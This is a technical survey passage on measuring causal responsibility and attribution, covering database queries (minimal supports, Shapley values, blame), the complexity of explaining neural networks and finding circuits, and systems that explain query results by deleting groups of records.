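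The ranking depends on the weight. With a weight of 1/size, three two-item supports outweigh an item that is sufficient alone. Bienvenu and colleagues also give a weight under which the size of the smallest support always decides the ranking, and another under which the number of supports does. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) extends these scores to databases with rules for inferring further facts, and acknowledges that the requirements do not identify a unique reasonable measure.

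These scores are easy to compute, which is their clearest advantage. Because minimal supports are small, a program can list them in polynomial time for any fixed conjunctive query and then add the weights. The same holds for any union of conjunctive queries, which returns "yes" if at least one of several queries does. Bienvenu and colleagues also show how to get the counts from ordinary SQL queries.

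| Query | Responsibility | Shapley value | Minimal supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| one change of plane | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| the three-line Burton query | polynomial | #P-hard | polynomial |
| round trip in three flights | NP-hard | #P-hard | polynomial |

The advantage disappears when supports can be arbitrarily long. If a query searches for a route of any length between two points, computing the scores is #P-hard, because it amounts to counting the routes that never visit a point twice. Computing them becomes easy again if the network has no cycles.

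### The case for keeping the Shapley value

Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the Shapley and Banzhaf values also meet all their requirements, and they find no conceptual reason to prefer either approach. They also prove that every weighted sum of minimal supports is a Shapley value for a different game. If each minimal support is weighted by 1/size and there are no exogenous rows, the wealth of a set in that game is the number of minimal supports it contains. So the approaches differ in whether they divide the answer itself or the number of ways to reach it.

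The minimal-support score, which divides the number of minimal supports among their members, can reward redundancy. Suppose the annual report in the prompt has the sentence A, the revenue table C, and three copies of the profit table B. The minimal supports are {A} and three pairs, each containing C and one copy of B. C scores 3/2 and A scores 1, and C is higher only because the report repeats B. The Shapley value is higher for A (0.55) than for C (0.30), and is 0.05 for each copy of B. Yuan and colleagues found that such copies are common in long documents, so this matters in practice.

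The transfer axiom is a replacement for linearity that makes sense for yes-or-no queries. It requires an item's scores for "*q*₁ or *q*₂" and "*q*₁ and *q*₂" to have the same sum as its scores for *q*₁ and *q*₂. Together with the other three axioms, it again singles out the Shapley value. Bienvenu and colleagues don't consider transfer obviously desirable, but they remark that their own scores satisfy it. The three-item example contradicts that remark. Let *q*₁ be "A is present" and *q*₂ be "B and C are present". A's minimal-support scores are 1 for "*q*₁ or *q*₂" and 1/3 for "*q*₁ and *q*₂", which sum to 4/3, but its scores of 1 for *q*₁ and 0 for *q*₂ sum to 1. A's Shapley values for the same four queries are 2/3, 1/3, 1 and 0, so both sums are 1. Anyone who finds transfer and efficiency convincing therefore has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

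The argument against the Shapley value is even weaker for language models, because the outcome is often a probability. Linearity and efficiency then mean the same as they do for numerical queries, and the scores divide up the change in probability that all the items produce together. Using minimal supports instead requires a yes-or-no outcome and a search for the supports.

### When adding a row can undo an answer

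In the earlier goblin example, the outcome needs either the user's request or a personality prompt without a prohibition, and the request, prompt and prohibition are all present. Abramovich and colleagues calculate the Banzhaf values for a formula of this form, *x*₁ ∨ (*x*₂ ∧ ¬*x*₃). The last column of the table gives scores from positive supports, a notion from *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*.

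| Item | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Positive supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1 |
| personality prompt | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| prohibition | −1/4 | −1/6 | 0 |

The prohibition has a negative value because adding it can prevent goblins but never produce them. The personality prompt has a positive value because it would produce goblins if the prohibition were absent. But the prohibition is present in this conversation, so only the request has any effect.

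Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. Suppose a query matches any recipe that has meat and wine, or fish but no wine, and the database holds one recipe with all three ingredients. Adding the wine row makes the query true if only the meat row is present, and makes it false if only the fish row is present. The wine row's Shapley value is therefore 0, even though the full recipe satisfies the query only through its meat and wine.

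*Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* avoids both problems by considering only the ways in which the query succeeds on the full database. In its main example, a query asks for a recipe with fish but no meat. Matelote Meunière qualifies, while Matelote Pochouse contains both. The paper defines two kinds of support:

- A signed support includes absent facts. Here it consists of the fish row for Meunière and the absence of a meat row for it, which score 1/2 each.
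- A positive support includes only rows that are present, and treats whatever is absent from the full database as background. The fish row for Meunière scores 1.

The fish row for Pochouse scores 0 in both cases, because the database also has a meat row for Pochouse. Signed supports are more informative, but a database can lack far more facts than it contains. For a fixed query, computing either version of the minimal-support score takes polynomial time. By contrast, deciding whether a row can ever change the answer, in either direction, is NP-complete in general.

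Both definitions depend on a query that marks which conditions are negative. A language model has no such query, so an investigator can learn that an instruction acts as a prohibition only by testing it together with other items.

### Blame as expected responsibility

All these scores assume that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's notion of blame takes into account what an agent believed before acting:

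```
blame(action) = sum, over the situations s the agent thinks possible, of
                probability of s × responsibility of the action in s
```

The situations may differ in their facts, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, or in how the world works, such as whether a drug has side effects. A situation contributes nothing if the outcome already held before the action.

In Chockler and Halpern's main example, ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks that all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, his responsibility is 1 in one situation out of ten and 0 in the rest, so each has blame 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks has responsibility 1 but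 blame 0. If he is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets, these values are reversed.

For a monotone outcome, the Banzhaf value is a special case of blame. Suppose an editor adds sentence A to an annual report without knowing whether the report already contains tables B and C, and gives each an even chance of being there. If both are there, a reader could already work out the margin, so adding A contributes nothing. In the other three of the four equally likely cases, the reader needs A to work out the margin, so A has responsibility 1. The editor's blame (or credit) is therefore 3/4, which is A's Banzhaf value.

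Blame also depends on whose beliefs count, and when. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Given the doctor's actual beliefs, the blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs the doctor would have had after doing so, the blame is high. OpenAI's blame for the goblins likewise depends on which beliefs count. Experiments on the reward signal can establish whether it caused the habit, but not whether the company should have foreseen it.

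The degree of blame can also change with what people learn afterwards. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, where a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs the neighbour an expected $30. Once he has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying. The farmer's blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

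### Causal share and fault

Courts do not always divide liability by causal share. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each has responsibility 1/2, but under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy has responsibility 0, but Chockler and Halpern expect a court would probably still hold him partly responsible.

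Judging moral fault requires still more information. A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has responsibility 1 for the death, but probably blame 0, because he did not expect it. Chockler and Halpern account for an agent's beliefs in their definitions, but deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives. They write that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done and how that would have turned out.

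## What has been proved about explaining neural networks

The hardness results for databases are about formulas such as A ∨ (B ∧ C), and a neural network can compute any such formula. Let A, B and C be 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is absent. A network with one hidden neuron, *h*, then computes O:

```
h = max(0, B + C − 1)
answer "yes" if A + h ≥ 1
```

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that a program can turn any formula made of "and", "or" and "not" into a multilayer perceptron in polynomial time. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then outputs that sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. For example, a neuron can represent "B and C" by outputting 1 only if both are present. A question that is hard for formulas is therefore at least as hard for these networks.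 Language models contain similar layers.

### Smallest changes and sufficient reasons

Barceló and colleagues compare multilayer perceptrons with decision trees and with single perceptrons, whose output depends only on whether one weighted sum reaches a threshold. All inputs are yes-or-no. They ask whether changing at most *k* inputs can flip the output, which for O amounts to finding a smallest removal set. They also study sufficient reasons, sets of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. When A, B and C are all present, the minimal sufficient reasons for O are its minimal supports.

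| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs flip the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* inputs? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |

(For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but there may be no quick way to confirm that none exists.)

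For a perceptron, it is easy to tell whether flipping at most *k* inputs can change the answer. Each input pushes the sum up or down by a fixed amount, so one can rank the inputs by their push and flip the top *k*. In a multilayer network, an input's effect depends on the other inputs. Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is hard for these networks by a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest points in a graph that together touch every link. A graph can be turned into a network with one input for each point and one hidden neuron for each link, which fires if both ends of the link are present. The network answers "yes" if any hidden neuron fires. When every point is present, changing the answer to "no" requires removing points that together touch every link.

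In databases, small supports are easy to list, but the smallest removal set can be hard to find. For neural networks, sufficient reasons, which correspond to supports, are harder to find than the smallest input change that alters the output. Running a monotone query on a support alone is enough to check that support. A network may not be monotone, so checking a sufficient reason requires showing that no combination of values for the remaining inputs changes the output.

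### Responsibility for features with many values

Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, reduces computing responsibility in databases to computing it for a classifier's input features. The classifier has one yes-or-no feature for each endogenous row and returns the query's answer on the rows marked "yes". Changing a feature from "yes" to "no" therefore deletes a row, so the hardness results for queries carry over to features.

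Many features have more than two values. In *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2023), a bank's classifier refuses a loan to an 18-year-old plumber but would grant it if he were 25. His age therefore has responsibility 1, and it would still have responsibility 1 if 25 were the only age that changed the decision. The RESP score, which Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, corrects for this by averaging over the possible values. With 1 for the output to be explained and 0 for the alternative, it works as follows:

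1. Keep the other features fixed and let the chosen feature vary as it does in some population. The score is the actual output minus the average output.
2. If the score is 0, change one other feature without changing the output, repeat step 1 and divide the result by 2. Try every such change and take the highest score.
3. If all these scores are 0, change two other features and divide by 3, and so on.

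Suppose A, B and C are each present in half the population, independently of one another. A scores 0 in step 1, because B and C keep O true. If we remove B, O depends on A and holds half the time, so A scores (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. B and C also score 1/4, so the three items tie, as they do under ordinary responsibility. If A were present in 90% of the population, its score would fall to (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05, although A would still be sufficient for O.

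Bertossi and colleagues want the score to depend on the population. Suppose a bank refuses Alice a loan, and its records include one successful applicant who was born in Luxembourg but is otherwise identical to her. Alice's birthplace is then a counterfactual cause of the refusal, but a poor explanation, because almost everyone else who differs from her only in birthplace was also refused.

However, someone has to choose the population. If features vary independently, it will include combinations of values that never occur in practice. If it contains only recorded customers, few will differ from a new applicant in just one feature. For 10,000 records with 30 features of ten values each, Bertossi and colleagues derive a bound on the chance that a random applicant has any nonzero score with a contingency of eight features or fewer. Their formula gives about 0.0002, though the paper prints a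 tenth of that. The bound assumes that applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of values, but real applicants are more alike. For a prompt, the equivalent choice is which other texts could have replaced sentence A.

Bertossi and colleagues tested RESP on a small two-layer network that predicts credit risk from 23 features, allowing contingencies of at most one feature. RESP gave an explanation for 919 of the 1,020 applicants whom the network rated as high risk. They also compared RESP with a method that reads the network's internal weights. For one applicant, raising an external credit estimate from 61 to 81 would have changed the rating, but the weight-based method ranked two other features higher, even though no change to either would have altered the rating. Large weights therefore do not reliably show which changes would alter an output.

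### SHAP scores and counting

A SHAP score is a feature's Shapley value in a game where each set of features is assigned the average output when those features keep their actual values and the rest vary. If A, B and C are again each present half the time, the empty set is assigned 5/8, B or C alone is assigned 3/4, and every other set is assigned 1. The SHAP scores are 5/24 for A and 2/24 each for B and C. They add up to 3/8, the difference between the actual output, 1, and the average, 5/8.

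Multiplying the average by the number of input combinations gives the number that produce "yes", here 5/8 × 8 = 5. A fast program for SHAP scores could therefore be used to count the solutions of a formula quickly. This counting problem is #P-hard even for formulas that join two-variable "or" clauses with "and" and contain no "not". Bertossi and colleagues conclude that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard even when the classifier is a known formula of this type. O is one of these formulas, because A ∨ (B ∧ C) equals (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C).

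The way the formula is written affects how easily its solutions can be counted. O is also equivalent to A ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ C), whose two halves can never both be true, so one can count the solutions of each half and add them to get 4 + 1 = 5. In his 2023 survey, Bertossi describes a proof that SHAP takes polynomial time for every circuit of logic gates with two properties: at most one input of each "or" can be true at a time, and the inputs of each "and" share no variables. Programs can convert decision trees to this form efficiently. They can also convert neural networks with binary weights and activations, but this may take exponential time.

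### Every actual cause of a prediction

Exact answers are possible for small problems, despite the hardness results. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds every actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, with a smallest contingency for each. The network's inputs are yes-or-no variables, and the user supplies a causal model of how they affect one another.

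In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. The applicant has high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure. High expenses are a cause because the score would be 0.41 without them. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but it needs a contingency. In the causal model, removing it would give this applicant unsecured exposure, which would keep the score high. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, "no", removing the negative cashflow brings the score below 0.5.

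An exhaustive search would have to consider three roles for each variable: part of the candidate cause, frozen, or free to follow its equation. For 28 variables, this makes 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. The algorithm avoids most of them:

1. Go through the candidate causes from small to large, skipping any that contain a cause already found.
2. For the current candidate, leave open which other variables are frozen. Pass ranges of values through the causal model and the network to get a lower and an upper bound on the output.
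3. If the outcome holds over the whole range, discard these options. If it fails over the whole range, the candidate is a cause.
4. Otherwise, pick one open variable, consider it once as frozen and once as free, and return to step 2 for each case. Continue until no smaller contingency is possible.

Calculating with ranges saves work. In the one-neuron network, if A and B are 0, then *h* is 0 for every value of C from 0 to 1, so one calculation covers both C = 0 and C = 1.

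On artificial test problems, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables within the 180-second limit. The median time at 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Exhaustive search worked only up to 20 variables. With ten variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons had little effect on the running time. Of the completed runs, 68.7% found more than one minimal cause, so a method that returns a single cause would often miss others.

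Strobel and colleagues also examined a network that flags households in a US food assistance programme for review. Treating its inputs as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the causal model.

A prompt may well have fewer than 28 removable passages, but the ranges would have to pass through billions of parameters and would tend to widen at each layer. The causal model also has variables only for the inputs and none for activity inside the network, so the algorithm could not determine whether sentence A stopped a language model from dividing the figures in B and C. That activity takes continuous values, and Strobel and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work.

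### Finding circuits

Researchers who look inside a network often search for a circuit, a subset of its components that is enough for a given behaviour. They test a circuit by ablating the other components, which means replacing their activity with a neutral or foreign value, such as zero. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study such searches in multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron as a component. Their main problems ask for at most *k* neurons of one of these kinds:

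- Sufficient circuit: neurons that reproduce the network's output on their own.
- Circuit ablation: neurons whose removal from the network changes the output.
- Circuit clamping: neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value.
- Circuit patching: neurons that give the network the output it has for another input when they take their values from that input.
- Necessary circuit: neurons that include at least one member of every sufficient circuit.

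Sufficient circuits correspond to supports, and necessary circuits to hitting sets of supports. For a monotone outcome, the solutions to the ablation problem would also be necessary circuits. But this can fail in a network, because removing some neurons can change the output even though a smaller circuit without them still produces the original output.

| Problem | One input, or a given list | All possible inputs |
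|---|---|---|
| sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ablation, clamping or patching | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| counting sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Adolfi and colleagues prove that these searches stay hard even for small circuits in shallow networks. One can test every set of *k* neurons, but the number of sets grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power *k*. For five neurons out of 10,000 there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets, and each neuron added to the set multiplies that number by more than a thousand. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time where the power does not grow with *k*. Under standard assumptions, finding a sufficient circuit or a set of neurons to ablate is not fixed-parameter tractable, even if one limits the number of layers, the numbers of input and output neurons,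 the sizes of the weights and the size of the set itself.

The corresponding database problem is fixed-parameter tractable. To find a removal set of at most *k* rows, an algorithm can pick any support that is still intact at each step and try removing each of its rows in turn, since the removal set must include one of them. A support has at most *m* rows for a query with *m* lines, so there are at most *mᵏ* branches, however large the database is. Bertossi reports a similar result for deciding whether a row's responsibility exceeds a threshold. This search fails for networks because nothing limits the size of a sufficient circuit, and because neurons can cancel one another out.

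Approximation does not help much. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or that can get within any percentage we choose of its size. They also rule out several kinds of randomised method. These results leave open whether an efficient method could achieve a cruder ratio, like the factor of *m* that Makhija and Gatterbauer guarantee for queries.

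One weaker goal is tractable. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. Binary search finds one for a given input:

1. Put the neurons in any order. The full network gives the right output, and we assume the empty one does not.
2. Remove the first half of the neurons. If the rest still gives the right output, the breaking point is further along. If not, look for one in the first half.
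3. Keep halving the interval until it contains a single neuron. Just before its removal the circuit works, and just after, it fails.

For 100,000 neurons, this takes about 17 tests. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed record of a well-known method from 2023, which goes through components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on the output. They argue that the method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look convincing on the inputs tested without being minimal or working on other inputs.

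### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimal circuit. They call a circuit faithful if it passes whatever test the investigator has chosen for agreement with the full network. Their example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components:

```
v1 = x2      v2 = x1      v3 = x1
v4 = x1 ⊕ x2      v5 = x1 ⊕ x2      v6 = 0
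```

The network combines all six components with ⊕ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the network's output is always *x*₂.

| Grade | What makes the circuit unfaithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some particular component | all six |
| locally minimal | removing any single component | v1, v2, v3 |
| subset-minimal | removing any one or more components | v2, v4 |
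| cardinally minimal | as above, and no faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

Local minimality is a leave-one-out test, and it can make unnecessary components look essential. In the circuit v1, v2, v3, the components v2 and v3 cancel each other out, so one can remove both together and keep only v1. But removing any single component breaks the circuit, so all three look essential. This is the opposite of the failure in the three-item example, where every item looked unnecessary.

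A common greedy method goes through the components once and removes each one the circuit does not need. If it starts at v1, it keeps the first five components and removes only v6. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the five components kept here already form one.

The greedy method works better if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The method keeps a component only when removing it would leave an unfaithful circuit, and under a monotone test every part of that unfaithful circuit is also unfaithful. Any smaller part of the final circuit lacks at least one kept component, so it is unfaithful too. The test in the example is not monotone, because v1 alone is faithful but adding v2 makes it unfaithful.

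Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass when components are added. To pass, a circuit must match the network across a region of inputs, whatever values the other components take, as long as inputs from a region at least as large could produce those values. Adding a component only replaces an arbitrary value with the computed one, which was already among the values tested. The proof also assumes that some input could produce any mixture of activity from different inputs. This is a strong assumption for a deep network, because each layer's activity is computed from the layer before.

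### Circuits and blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit is not always the smallest. Suppose {A} and {B, C} are both subset-minimal circuits. If the greedy method tries removing A first, it ends with {B, C}, although {A} is smaller.

To find a smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. No circuit that lacks every member of a blocking set is faithful. For a monotone test, the smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and vice versa. This is the hitting-set duality of database repairs. In databases, one usually starts with the supports, because the query provides them. For networks, Hadad and colleagues start with removals:

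1. Remove each set of *t* components from the full network, starting with *t* = 1, and record the sets whose removal makes the network unfaithful.
2. Use a solver to compute a smallest hitting set of the recorded sets.
3. If the hitting set is a faithful circuit, it is a smallest one. Otherwise, increase *t* by one and repeat.

When the components are A, B and C, removing any one of them does not end O, so the first hitting set is empty and fails the test. Removing pairs gives the blocking sets {A, B} and {A, C}. Their smallest hitting set is {A}, which is faithful. Even if the search stops early, the size of the smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because every faithful circuit must include a member of every blocking set. In some of the experiments by Hadad and colleagues, the greedy method's circuits matched this bound, so they were as small as possible.

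The certification method places a copy of the circuit next to the full network and uses a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. One experiment compared circuits certified over a small neighbourhood of each image with circuits found by testing only sampled images. It used 100 circuits of each kind for every dataset, with neurons as components for MNIST (handwritten digits) and image filters for the other datasets.

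| Dataset | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, sampled / certified | Average time, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust because the method removes a component only if it can certify the result. The more informative finding is that few of the sampled circuits were robust, even though about three more neurons were enough for robustness on MNIST. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

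### What hardness means for one trained model

NP-hardness describes only the worst case. The proofs use networks designed to encode problems such as vertex cover, and training may never produce similar ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think experiments so far suggest otherwise, because existing methods often disagree and return unfaithful circuits. Nobody has identified anything in language models comparable to the key constraints that made a hard query easy in the TPC-H benchmark.

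Hardness also does not prevent an investigator from finding a good circuit in a particular network. One run is enough to check that a proposed circuit reproduces the output for a single input, but showing that no smaller circuit does so is much harder. Adolfi and colleagues note that the NP-complete problems can be translated into logic puzzles that standard solvers often handle well in practice. Under the usual assumptions, no efficient translation of this kind exists for circuits that must be sufficient over all possible inputs.

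An exact answer for one model may be feasible if its structure is known. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks which input variables can be removed without changing any of a system's decisions, and proves that checking even one removal is coNP-complete in general. Simas nevertheless answers the question for a trained digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks with four possible values each. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, but the classifier is a decision tree in which each leaf covers a group of inputs with the same prediction, so it is enough to compare the leaves. Eleven blocks preserve every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 are needed to preserve every prediction on all possible inputs.

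A polynomial-time method can still be too slow. The number of tests needed to guarantee a locally minimal circuit can grow with the square of the number of components, so 100,000 neurons can require about 10 billion tests. Each test requires running the network at least once, and certifying the result over a region of inputs takes far longer.

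## Experiments that delete groups of records described by a condition

The methods so far look for a small set of items that decides an outcome, but a few items seldom decide an average or total. An hourly average may combine thousands of sensor readings, so deleting one reading hardly changes it. Several systems therefore delete every record that satisfies a readable condition, such as "sensor 15, low voltage", and measure how much the result changes.

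In the three-item example, the condition "genre is Musical" covers A and C, which form a minimal removal set. The other minimal removal set is {A, B}. A search over simple conditions on one table would miss it, because A is in the genre table and B is in the director table.

### Influence on an average

Wu and Madden (2013), in *Scorpion*, describe a system that explains odd points in charts of totals and averages. The user marks some points as outliers, indicates whether they are too high or too low, and marks other points as normal. This is their example, with temperatures from three sensors:

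| Hour | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Average | Voltage of sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 am | 34 | 35 | 35 | 34.7 | 2.63 |
| 12 pm | 35 | 35 | 100 | 56.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 pm | 35 | 35 | 80 | 50 | 2.3 |

The other two sensors always have a voltage of at least 2.64. The user marks the last two averages as too high and the first as normal.

A condition's influence on one average is the change it causes divided by the number of readings it deletes. Deleting the reading of 100 lowers the noon average to 35, an influence of 21.7. Deleting a reading of 35 raises the average to 67.5, which is the wrong direction, so its influence is −10.8. The full score also penalises changes to normal points:

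```
score = λ × (mean influence on the outliers)
        − (1 − λ) × (largest absolute influence on a normal point)
```

The user chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1/2, "sensor 3" scores 18.33/2 − 0.17/2 = 9.08, with the subtraction because it also deletes a normal reading at 11 am. "Voltage below 2.4" deletes nothing from that hour, so it scores 9.17.

Scorpion's conditions use only attributes that the query neither averages nor groups by, such as sensor and voltage. They don't simply select the hottest readings, because it is unclear how many of those to delete, and they may have nothing in common. Users can also adjust how much the number of deleted records matters by having Scorpion divide by that number to the power *c* instead of by the number itself. At *c* = 0 the number doesn't matter, and higher values favour narrower conditions.

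The number of possible conditions grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so Scorpion takes shortcuts that depend on the calculation. For averages and standard deviations, it splits the records into regions of similar influence, as a decision tree does, then merges neighbouring regions as long as this raises the score. For totals and counts, it starts with conditions on one attribute and combines them, dropping unpromising ones.

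The rule for dropping conditions has to account for influence being divided by group size. If all values are positive, a narrower condition can't change a total more than a broader one, but it can have a higher influence because it covers fewer records. For example, three records with influences of 1, 50 and 100 average 50.3, while the last two alone average 75. Since an average can't exceed its largest member, Scorpion drops a condition if its most influential record has a lower influence than the best condition found so far. On artificial data, the shortcuts were up to 150 times faster than an exhaustive search and gave results of similar quality.

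Wu and Madden also tested Scorpion on two real datasets, and each search took a few seconds. The first dataset had 2.3 million readings from 61 sensors. In one test, a failing sensor reported temperatures above 100°C, and the user marked 20 hours as outliers and 13 as normal. Scorpion correctly returned "sensor 15". With *c* near 1, it added ranges of voltage and light in which that sensor's readings were about 20 degrees higher still.

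The second dataset had 116,448 expenses from the 2012 US presidential election. The Obama campaign typically spent about $5,000 a day, but up to $13 million on some days in June. For seven days when spending exceeded $10 million, Scorpion returned a condition that selected media purchases from the firm GMMB Inc. in one expense report. These purchases averaged $2.7 million each. When *c* was below 0.1, Scorpion dropped the report number from the condition, which then covered all the expenses above $1 million.

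Scorpion can check a condition's effect exactly by recomputing the total or average without the deleted records, although it approximates some scores while merging regions.

### Deletions that spread to other tables

Scorpion works on a single table. When records in several tables depend on one another, deleting one may make others meaningless. *A Formal Approach to Finding Explanations for Database Queries* (Roy and Suciu, 2014) handles this with foreign keys, which are columns that refer to rows in another table. For example, a table of authorships refers to tables of authors and papers. Deleting an author also deletes their authorships, as in ordinary databases. Roy and Suciu add an optional reverse rule, under which deleting an authorship also deletes the paper, because the paper would not exist without each of its authors.

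The intervention for a condition is the smallest set of rows whose deletion meets three requirements:

1. No combination of linked rows that satisfies the condition remains.
2. The deletions follow the foreign-key rules.
3. Every remaining row still links up with rows in all the other tables.

Suppose the condition is "author JG, year 2001", and JG wrote one paper that year, with a colleague. The intervention deletes JG's authorship record, then the paper's record, then the colleague's authorship record. Both authors remain in the database because they have other papers.

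An outcome can have many minimal removal sets, but Roy and Suciu prove that each condition has exactly one smallest intervention, because of the third requirement. If a condition describes a chain with two links, deleting either link would break the chain, but the remaining link would no longer belong to a complete chain, so the intervention deletes both.

In the film database, the intervention for "Humphrey Burton" deletes B, C and the row linking him to *Candide*. (The linking row was exogenous before, but these rules don't make that distinction.) The outcome O survives because A remains. The intervention for "Tim Burton" deletes A but leaves B and C, so O survives again. Deleting groups therefore has the same weakness as the leave-one-out test if the backup lies outside the group.

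To rank conditions, Roy and Suciu recompute the result after each intervention. If the user thinks a number is too high, the best condition is the one whose deletion lowers it most. Their main dataset has records of about four million births in the United States in 2010, including the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's health from 0 to 10. Among babies of Asian mothers, 242,593 had a good score (7 or more) and 3,058 a poor one, a ratio of 79.3. These conditions lowered it the most:

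| Deleted births | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| mother married | 62.3 |
| prenatal care from the first trimester | 75.1 |
| mother did not smoke | 75.3 |
| mother had at least 16 years of education | 75.6 |
| mother aged 30–34 | 75.8 |

Running a query for each condition would be slow. Many databases have a "data cube" operation that counts the records for every combination of attribute values in a single query, including combinations that leave some attributes open. One cube counts the good scores and another the poor ones. For "mother married", the program subtracts the married mothers' entry from the total in each cube and divides one result by the other. Subtraction is valid here because deleting the records that satisfy a condition doesn't delete any others. With four attributes, computing all the ratios on the full dataset took less than four seconds. With eight attributes there were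 over 71,000 conditions and the time rose steeply.

Roy and Suciu's top conditions for explaining the peak in industrial conference papers around 2000 were affiliations with IBM and Bell Labs. Deleting the matching records flattens the peak. Roy notes that the rows an intervention deletes depend on the condition and the data but not on the user's question. A later system therefore computes interventions in advance and reuses them for new questions.

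### Complaints about queries that call a model

If a query calls a trained model, an odd result may be due to the model's training data. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that counts the customers a model expects to leave. A change to a shop's website introduces errors into the training data, and the count drops suddenly after the next training run. The user may not know which predictions are wrong, only that the count is too low.

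Their system, Rain, takes a complaint such as "this count should be 49" and looks for the smallest set of training records whose deletion would resolve it. It returns individual records, so the user still has to work out what they have in common. The more accurate of its two methods works like this:

1. Write the query's result as a provenance formula over the model's predictions.
2. Replace each yes-or-no prediction with the model's probability for it. Replace "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).
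3. Use an influence function to estimate how deleting each training record would change the gap between the result and the complaint.
4. Delete the ten highest-ranked records, retrain, and repeat.

Step 2 makes the result change smoothly with the model's parameters, which the influence function requires, but it treats the parts of the formula as independent. Suppose a model assigns A, B and C a probability of 1/2 each. For A ∨ (B ∧ C), step 2 gives 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.625, which is correct. For the equivalent formula (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C), it gives 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.5625, which is too low because A occurs in both parts, so they are not independent.

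Rain's other method first uses an integer program to choose which predictions to correct, then looks for the training records responsible for them. This works badly when many different corrections would satisfy the complaint. For example, if a count is too low by one, changing any "no" prediction to "yes" would correct it.

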